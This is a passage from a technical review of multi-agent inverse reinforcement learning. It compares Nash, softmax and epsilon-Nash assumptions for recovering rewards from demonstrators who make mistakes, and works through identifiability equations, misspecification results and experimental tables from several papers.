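where R is the largest possible reward, |S|, |A| and |B| are the numbers of states and of each agent's actions, and Δ is the lowest probability that either agent gives to any action. This assumes a simulator that the observer can query at any state and joint action. Their earlier bound for a deterministic Nash equilibrium is the same without Δ⁴. In the defection game, that factor multiplies the bound by about 190 at τ = 1 and by more than 10¹⁷ at τ = 0.1. The two bounds also measure ε differently, since the softmax version counts gains in the game with entropy added.

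### Solving for the payoffs

Zero-sum games are easier, because both players' choices provide information about the same payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, turn the QRE condition into linear equations. Let Q(a, b) be the payoff to the first player, and let μ and ν be the two players' policies. Comparing each action with action 1 gives

Σ ν(b) [Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)), summed over b

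Σ μ(a) [Q(a, b) − Q(a, 1)] = −τ log(ν(b)/ν(1)), summed over a

The observer can estimate μ and ν from frequencies, so if τ is known, only the payoffs are unknown. If each player has ten actions, there are 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. The weights are identifiable exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank d, meaning that d of the equations are independent.

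Matching pennies makes a small example. Suppose the Mismatcher pays the Matcher x if both coins show heads, y if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. If the Matcher shows heads with probability p and the Mismatcher with probability q, the equations are

q x − (1 − q) y = τ log(p/(1 − p))

p x − (1 − p) y = −τ log(q/(1 − q))

With x = 3, y = 1 and τ = 1, the QRE has p = 0.511 and q = 0.261. Solving the equations with these frequencies gives prizes of 3 and 1. In the Nash equilibrium, both players show heads a quarter of the time. These frequencies determine that the heads prize is three times the tails prize, but not the size of either. So in this game, the softmax assumption adds only the size of the prizes relative to τ.

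The equations have a unique solution unless p = q, which happens only when the two prizes are equal. Both players then choose each action half the time, and any common prize fits. Sampling error also matters more when p and q are close. In the example, where they differ by 0.25, recording the Matcher's frequency as 0.52 instead of 0.511 changes the inferred prizes to 2.82 and 0.89.

When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues report a confidence set of all weight vectors that satisfy the estimated equations to within a tolerance and whose length is at most a chosen limit. With N observations, this set approaches the true feasible set at a rate of 1/√N. In the 2025 version, they also suggest choosing the shortest vector that fits. In matching pennies with equal prizes, this rule would set both prizes to zero.

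For Markov games, the observer solves the same equations at each step to find Q, which now includes the value of future play, then subtracts the discounted expected value of the next state to get the immediate reward. Errors carry over from later steps to earlier ones, so a unique reward at one step requires the rank condition to hold at that step and all later ones. The observer also has to estimate how the state changes. The basic guarantee requires the demonstrators to visit every state often enough at every step. A second version drops this requirement by assuming that policies in different states share parameters, but guarantees accuracy only on average over the states visited.

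Liao and colleagues tested the method on simulated players. In a game with four actions against six and two features, the payoff errors fell at close to the predicted 1/√N rate. In a six-by-six game with six features, the payoffs weren't identifiable and the estimates didn't converge to the true ones, yet the play they predicted did. The same contrast appears in a Markov game with four states and six steps:

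| Sample size | Error in reward | Error in predicted play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

An error that shrinks at the 1/√N rate should fall by 68% with ten times as much data. The error in predicted play fell by 66%, but the error in the reward fell by only 41% and seems to be levelling off. An accurate prediction of play in the original game is therefore weak evidence that the recovered reward is right.

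### When the temperature is unknown

Liao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the temperature τ. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates τ as well, using a known norm of the weights to fix the scale. It first solves the linear equations by least squares for the ratio of the weights to τ, then divides the known norm by the norm of this ratio to get τ, and multiplies the ratio by τ to get the weights. The answer is unique exactly when the rank condition holds and the players don't both play uniformly at random.

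The paper proves that errors in the weights and the temperature fall at a rate of 1/√N, provided that no action is too rare. Simulations matched this rate closely. In a Markov game with eight states, the error in the reward fell at nearly the same rate when the observer had to estimate the state transitions.

To measure how assuming a wrong temperature affects the error, the paper used ten-by-ten games with a true temperature τ of 2, weights of norm 1 and 10,000 observations. Liao and colleagues' method had an average error of 0.14 with τ correctly set to 2, 0.50 with τ set to 1, and 1.04 with τ set to 4. The new method, which estimated τ, had an error of 0.12.

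Nearly all of the older method's large error is a matter of scale. Halving the assumed temperature halves every inferred weight, which by itself gives an error of 0.5, and doubling it gives an error of 1. The new method probably does slightly better than the older method with the true temperature because it is given the true norm. It therefore needs outside knowledge of the norm instead of the temperature, and which is easier to obtain depends on the application.

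### How much irrationality helps

If a leader can choose what a softmax follower responds to, the follower's mistakes make its payoffs much easier to learn. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds. In one of their examples, the follower's payoff is 0.9 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, whatever the leader does. The table gives the leader's payoffs.

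| | Follower takes action 1 | Follower takes action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader plays X | 100 | 0.9 |
| Leader plays Y | −99 | 1.1 |

A perfectly rational follower never takes action 1, so the leader should play Y. But if the follower takes action 1 more than about one time in a thousand, the leader does better with X. A leader who has only seen a rational follower can't tell that action 1 is nearly as good for the follower as action 2, so the leader can't foresee that a less careful follower would often choose it.

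Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with m actions can recover all the follower's relevant payoffs from the follower's policies under m commitments, however many actions n the follower has. The log-ratios of the action probabilities in each policy give n − 1 payoff differences, so m policies give the m(n − 1) differences that affect the follower's choices. A best response to the same commitment would show only which action had the highest payoff. With rational followers, earlier methods could need exponentially many observations in the size of the game.

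In practice the leader sees single actions and has to estimate the policies. The number of observations needed is then proportional to

m log(mn/δ) / (ρ ε²)

where ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action, 1 − δ is the required confidence, and the payoff error is ετ. A more rational follower has a smaller ρ, so rare mistakes take longer to measure. In simulations with ten actions each, learning was slow when the follower was very noisy and erratic when it was nearly rational. Wu and colleagues improved results for nearly rational followers by changing the leader's policy whenever the responses concentrated on a single action, but even this worked less well as the follower approached perfect rationality. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses the same softmax model for followers with continuous actions.

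A single choice between two actions shows why a moderate amount of noise is best. Suppose the better action is worth g more, the player takes the worse one with probability p, and the observer knows τ. With N choices, the standard error of the inferred gap is approximately

τ / √(N p(1 − p))

For a given gap g, the standard error is smallest at τ ≈ 0.42g, where the player makes a mistake 8.3% of the time. An observer can then estimate the gap to within about 15% from a hundred choices. At τ = 0.1g, a hundred choices would almost certainly contain no mistakes, and the observer could tell only that the gap was large. At τ = 5g, the player makes a mistake 45% of the time, and the standard error is as large as the gap. The player who cooperates 12 times in 100 is close to the ideal demonstrator. Yu and colleagues wanted an equilibrium concept that could tolerate sub-optimal actions, but those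 actions are some of the best data an observer has for inferring rewards.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same for single agents and other kinds of irrationality. They simulated agents with biases such as optimism or short-sightedness in random environments, and gave the observer a correct model of the bias. With enough data, all but one type of bias had some setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. They also proved that a softmax agent can be arbitrarily more informative than a rational one.

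### When the model of mistakes is wrong

These gains depend on knowing how the agents make mistakes. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased agents as merely noisy, the inferred reward could be worse than the observer's initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noise.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify exactly which errors in the assumed model of behaviour are harmless for a single agent. Under their strict test, an error is harmless if the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. For a softmax model, only an error in the temperature is harmless, and the same holds for the maximum-entropy model, which also counts the entropy of later actions. For a model that assumes optimal behaviour, no error is harmless. Exact Nash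 equilibrium assumes that each agent acts optimally against fixed opponents, so it is at least as fragile.

The softmax model does better on a weaker test, which requires only that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. The model passes whenever the agent gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often in every state. For example, a driver might usually take the main road but slip at random, taking the side road and running red lights equally often. A softmax observer would correctly infer that the main road is best, but would also conclude that the driver minds running red lights no more than taking the side road.

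This tolerance applies to a softmax that leaves out later entropy. In the two-door example at τ = 1, a maximum-entropy agent would pick the right door 64% of the time even if the left door gave 0.1 more reward. An observer who left out later entropy would infer that the right door gave more. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly ranks the maximum-entropy model between the softmax and optimality models in robustness.

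Even an error in temperature can distort the recovered reward more in a game than with one agent. In the earlier matching pennies game with prizes of 3 for heads and 1 for tails, a Matcher with a temperature of 1 and a Mismatcher with a temperature of 2 show heads 58.7% and 33.8% of the time. An observer who assumes that both have a temperature of 1 infers prizes of 1.21 and 0.09, so the heads prize appears to be about 14 times the tails prize instead of three times. If the observer got both temperatures wrong by the same factor, the inferred prizes would be rescaled but keep their ratio.

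Skalse and Abate show that none of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong state transitions, except in trivial environments where the discount factor has no effect on the optimal policy. In a Markov game, the transitions an agent faces depend on the other agents' policies, so an observer who misjudges those policies also gets the transitions wrong. The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly evaluate the cheaper one. An observer who doesn't realise this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the observer mistakes the worst possible choice for the best and infers nearly the opposite of the true reward.

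Skalse and Abate's results rule out guarantees, but they don't show that every small error leads to a bad inference. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that small, carefully constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of behaviour, so a better model of people's mistakes gives a better guarantee on the reward. They check their results with simulated and human data.

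## Do experiments favour either side?

The experiments in the two papers don't favour either side, because the algorithms they compare differ in much more than their equilibrium concept. In other studies that vary or model how sub-optimal the demonstrators are, a method based on Nash equilibrium handles one kind of mistake, and softmax methods do well with softmax demonstrators. But none of these studies changes the equilibrium concept alone.

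### The results from 2019 and 2020

Both papers use particle worlds, simple simulations in which agents move around a plane. In both, the demonstrators learned from the true reward, and the imitators trained on 200 recorded episodes of up to 50 steps.

Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, the earlier algorithm of Song and colleagues, on three tasks. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to reach three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to the right landmark. In keep-away, an agent heads for a target landmark while an adversary, which has to guess the target, tries to block the agent.

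| | Demonstrators | MA-AIRL | MA-GAIL | Random play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation, average return | −43.2 | −47.5 | −52.8 | −391.3 |
| Communication, average return | −12.71 | −12.73 | −12.81 | −125.8 |
| Navigation, correlation with true reward | | 0.882 | 0.556 | |
| Communication, correlation with true reward | | 0.848 | 0.612 | |
| Keep-away, correlation with true reward | | 0.694 | 0.445 | |

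The two algorithms perform similarly at imitation. In navigation, MA-GAIL loses less than 3% of the demonstrators' advantage over random play, and MA-AIRL just over 1%. In communication, their scores differ by 0.08, well below the reported spread of about 1.6 across training runs. In keep-away, Yu and colleagues tested learned policies against the original experts. The expert agent earned −6.80 against the expert adversary, −6.92 against MA-GAIL's and −7.37 against MA-AIRL's, with a spread of about 0.3.

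The recovered rewards differ much more. Yu and colleagues attribute MA-GAIL's low correlations to its discriminator, which stops providing information once the imitators resemble the demonstrators. In navigation, MA-GAIL's correlation with the true reward starts high and falls as training continues. The same thing happens when a single agent learns by this kind of adversarial imitation, so it isn't evidence against Nash equilibrium.

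Liu and colleagues used the same three tasks and added predator-prey, in which three slow predators chase a faster prey. They report the reward gap, the absolute difference between the imitators' and demonstrators' scores, averaged over training runs. They also tested NC-DAIL, a version of CoDAIL whose policies don't take the other agents' actions into account.

| Reward gap | CoDAIL | NC-DAIL | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL | Random play |
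| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 186.0 |
| Navigation | 6.2 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 322.1 |
| Keep-away | 0.27 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 12.27 | 28.3 |
| Predator-prey | 10.5 | 27.6 | 15.8 | 279.5 | 100.7 |

CoDAIL has the smallest gap on every task, though only by a tiny margin in communication. MA-AIRL had matched the experts at keep-away a year earlier but does badly at it here, and in predator-prey it ends up almost three times as far from the demonstrators as random play. Liu and colleagues write that this surprised them.

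### A misprint in the raw scores

The paper's appendix lists the scores behind these gaps. In predator-prey, the rows for MA-GAIL and the demonstrators are identical, including the spreads and the total of 65.2, so one of them must be wrong.

The 65.2 probably belongs to MA-GAIL, and the demonstrators' row is a copy of it, because the other results are all consistent with a demonstrator total of 69.0. MA-AIRL scored −210.5, a gap of 279.5 from the demonstrators. Random play scored −31.7 with a gap of 100.7, and CoDAIL scored 79.4 with a gap of 10.5.

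With that correction, MA-GAIL's average score is 3.8 below the demonstrators', while CoDAIL's is 10.5 above. MA-GAIL still has the larger reward gap because its scores varied more between runs, and the gap is the average of each run's distance from the demonstrators' score. So CoDAIL imitated the demonstrators more consistently in predator-prey, although MA-GAIL's average score was closer to theirs.

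The gap also counts any improvement on the demonstrators as error. In navigation, MA-AIRL, MA-GAIL and NC-DAIL all scored slightly better than the demonstrators, and CoDAIL scored slightly worse. The gap is a reasonable way to grade imitation, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better play.

The agents' positions provide better evidence for CoDAIL. Liu and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the imitators' positions and the demonstrators', using a single random seed. In the communication task it was 6.4 for CoDAIL and between 34 and 39 for the other three algorithms, even though all four had nearly the same reward gap. In keep-away it was 3.1 for CoDAIL and at least 46 for the others. CoDAIL seems to reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour more faithfully on these tasks.

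### Why these results don't test the dispute

In both papers, reinforcement learning trained the demonstrators to score as highly as they could, so any mistakes came from imperfect training, not from design. Neither paper measured those mistakes, and the demonstrators may not have been equally good in both. Dividing the 2020 scores by the number of agents brings random play close to its 2019 scores, so the 2020 scores appear to be totals over all the agents. If so, the navigation demonstrators earned about −60 each in 2020, compared with −43 in 2019.

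Testing the epsilon-Nash claim would also require holding all but one of the demonstrators fixed, training the remaining agent to exploit them, and recording how much it gained. The reward gap doesn't measure this gain. It only compares the imitators' scores with the demonstrators', so it would be zero even if the imitators perfectly copied demonstrators who played very badly.

The algorithms' labels are also misleading, because neither MA-GAIL nor MA-AIRL trains its policies to satisfy the equilibrium concept it starts from. So ranking the algorithms doesn't rank Nash equilibrium against LSBRE or epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

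CoDAIL seems to benefit most from its model of the other agents. NC-DAIL uses the same framework without that model, and its gap in keep-away is 1.81, close to MA-GAIL's 1.96. Adding the model reduces the gap to 0.27. Liu and colleagues also trained the demonstrators with this kind of model, so CoDAIL had the same structure as the agents it was copying.

One setting, the temperature τ, connects Liu and colleagues' experiments to their proof, because the proof's epsilon is proportional to τ. When they varied τ in navigation, the reward gap changed little. They suggest that the policy's entropy changes only gently in this task because the actions are discrete. Whatever the reason, the result doesn't show whether a small epsilon is better than a large one.

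How often they updated the discriminator relative to the policy mattered far more:

| Discriminator updates : policy updates | Reward gap in navigation |
| --- | --- |
| 1 : 4 | 2,541 |
| 1 : 2 | 12 |
| 1 : 1 | 6 |
| 2 : 1 | 1,136 |
| 4 : 1 | 2,949 |

An adversarial method can fail completely because of a training setting that has nothing to do with equilibrium, and this may be what happened to MA-AIRL in predator-prey. Its agents imitated worse than random play. Badly tuned training can easily cause that, but it would be strange for a mistaken equilibrium concept to do so.

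### Nash equilibrium with demonstrators who slip

A year before the incompatibility claim, Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, presented a Nash-based method for two-player zero-sum games in which the demonstrators make mistakes. The method computes Nash policies for the current reward estimate, then estimates how much each demonstrator would lose by playing its recorded actions against a Nash opponent. It adjusts the reward to reduce the total loss, recomputes the Nash policies and repeats. To keep the loss estimate manageable, it uses the demonstrator's recorded action only at the first step and Nash policies after that.

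A method that assumes exact equilibrium requires this loss to be zero. Wang and Klabjan only try to make it small, so a few bad actions don't rule out a reward function.

Wang and Klabjan's test is a chasing game on a five-by-five grid, with two predators against two prey. Each prey is some distance from its nearest predator, and the predators' reward is minus the larger of these two distances. The game has 390,625 states. Wang and Klabjan computed Nash policies for the true reward and then made each player slip 5%, 10% or 20% of the time, usually by turning the intended move 90 degrees. At 20%, all four players make their intended moves in only 41% of steps.

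| Share of moves that slip | Correlation with true reward | Predators' loss | Prey's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.65 | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 0.66 | 13.3% | 9.3% |

The last two columns show how much worse the learned policies did than Nash policies under the true reward. Quadrupling the slips hardly affected the correlation and made the policies only slightly worse. Two older methods that assume optimal demonstrators never had a correlation stronger than 0.31, and their predators did between 24% and 200% worse than Nash predators. Wang and Klabjan had to rework both methods to run on a game this large, which may have hurt the methods' results.

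So a Nash-based method can handle demonstrators who are irrational in this way. But some of the information about the reward came from outside the demonstrations, because the method also favours rewards that fall as the average distance between predators and prey grows. If all four players stand on random squares, the correlation between that distance alone and the true reward is roughly 0.75 in magnitude, higher than any in the table. The figure would differ for positions that arise in real play. The older methods also used the same preference and still did badly. Wang and Klabjan show that early in training, when this preference dominated, the prey went to opposite corners instead of running from the predators. The quality of the final policies is therefore better evidence for the method than the correlation is.

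A method like this also has trouble recovering the size of the reward. For the player who cooperates 12 times in 100 in the defection game, it would correctly conclude that the player prefers to defect, because the average loss is 12% of the payoff gap under that preference and 88% under the opposite one. But the loss is smallest when the gap is zero, so the method needs a further constraint to keep the gap from shrinking to zero. Wang and Klabjan use a penalty that keeps the reward's variance near a chosen value, but the recovered rewards still covered a narrower range as the players chose sub-optimal actions more often.

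These slips also don't depend on how much is at stake, unlike softmax mistakes. Wang and Klabjan didn't test their method on softmax demonstrators or compare it with one based on softmax or entropy.

### Softmax demonstrators and human drivers

Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021), in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, assume the opposite, that every agent follows a softmax policy. They extend a single-agent method called continuous inverse optimal control (CIOC), which approximates the reward near the recorded path to solve for the policy directly. The demonstrators in their simulations also follow softmax policies.

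When two agents approached a crossing on different roads, CIOC did almost as well as the new method, even though it treats the other agent as a moving obstacle. CIOC failed when one agent tried to influence the other. In one task, agent 2 is rewarded for being near agent 1, and agent 1 is rewarded when agent 2 is close to a certain spot, so agent 1 leads agent 2 there. CIOC couldn't learn this part of agent 1's reward because it assumes that agent 2's path is fixed, whatever agent 1 does. In another task, one agent should push the other towards a goal, but with the reward CIOC inferred, the pusher stood still.

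These results are a good reason to model the interaction as a game. They aren't evidence for preferring softmax to Nash equilibrium, because the method that did badly also uses softmax.

Neumeyer and colleagues also explain why some experiments could never separate the two. In linear-quadratic games, softmax players take the Nash action on average. The true reward, suitably rescaled, maximises the likelihood in these games even if the demonstrators play an exact Nash equilibrium. Only the spread of the actions could then show which equilibrium the demonstrators were in.

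Mehr and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They simulated two or three agents that head for their goals while avoiding one another, and recorded 200 demonstrations. They compared their softmax method with CIOC and with the 2021 method, which assumes exact Nash equilibrium and attributes any discrepancies to noisy sensors. From new starting positions, the costs inferred by the softmax method led to behaviour closest to that under the true costs.

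The test's design favoured that method. Mehr and colleagues generated the demonstrations from the softmax equilibrium that it assumes, then used the same equilibrium to generate behaviour from the costs each method inferred. A win for the Nash-based method would therefore have been surprising.

Mehr and colleagues also used the only human data in any of these experiments, 87 recordings of cars merging onto a highway in China. In each recording, the merging car and the car behind it are the players, and the car in front is an obstacle. Nobody knows the drivers' true costs, so they compared how well each method predicted the cars' positions over five seconds. The softmax method had clearly smaller errors than CIOC. The Nash-based method predicted jerky paths that Mehr and colleagues describe as unrealistic.

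This counts slightly in favour of softmax, but the two methods also differ in how they compute and fit the equilibrium. A standard formula for how drivers follow the car in front, which doesn't involve an equilibrium, predicted positions about as well as the softmax method when fitted to the same recordings. All the methods did worse at predicting the distances between cars than their speeds.

### The missing experiment

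A decisive experiment would compare observers that differ only in the equilibrium they assume, with the same recordings, family of possible rewards and fitting procedure. It would also need more than one kind of demonstrator, because an observer has an advantage when the demonstrators behave as it assumes.

The earlier version of matching pennies, in which the Mismatcher pays the Matcher 3 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, shows how much this matters. One pair of demonstrators plays the Nash equilibrium but chooses at random 20% of the time, so both show heads 30% of the time. The other pair plays the softmax equilibrium at τ = 1 (51.1% heads for the Matcher and 26.1% for the Mismatcher). The table gives the ratio of the heads prize to the tails prize that each observer would infer from unlimited data. The true ratio is 3.

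| Demonstrators | Observer assumes Nash with 20% slips | Observer assumes softmax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash with 20% slips | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Softmax | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Each observer is right about the demonstrators it expects and wrong about the others. The softmax observer also makes a second mistake with the slipping players. Both show heads equally often, which a softmax equilibrium with unequal prizes can only approach as the prizes grow without limit. The observer therefore takes careless players for perfectly rational ones playing for enormous stakes. (The Nash observer has to know the slip rate in advance, because these frequencies don't determine it.)

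An experiment that tested only one row of this table would favour one side, and which side would depend on the row. Mehr and colleagues' simulations correspond to the bottom row. Wang and Klabjan's are closer to the top row, but without the softmax observer.

Both pairs of players are in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.28, so both meet Liu and colleagues' condition, and an observer can't use it to decide which ratio to infer. In the full experiment, the experimenter would measure epsilon by computing how much each demonstrator could gain by deviating under the true reward, then use it to match the different kinds of demonstrator. Softmax players, players who slip at random and players who reason only a step or two ahead should all lose the same amount on average. Otherwise the experimenter could mistake a difference in the number of errors for a difference in their type.

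The games should be small enough to solve exactly, so that training problems like those in predator-prey can't affect the result. They should have one equilibrium under each concept, and the concepts should predict clearly different behaviour, which rules out linear-quadratic games. The rewards should depend on few enough unknowns for the recordings to determine them. The experimenter would score each observer on the reward it recovers, ignoring scale, and on how well it predicts play after the payoffs change.

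If Yu and colleagues' worry is justified, the Nash observer's errors should grow faster than the softmax observer's as the demonstrators become less rational, whatever kind of mistakes the demonstrators make. If each observer is more accurate only with the kind of demonstrator it assumes, the choice between them depends on how real agents make mistakes.

Laboratory games could answer that last question, though simulations can't. Wright and Leyton-Brown have already compared behavioural models on the same human data, and Nash equilibrium with random slips did badly. But the models were given the payoffs. An inverse version would hide the payoffs from the observers and pay the players in several games by the same rule, with only a few unknown numbers. The experimenters could vary how many mistakes players make, for example by giving some of them less time to decide.
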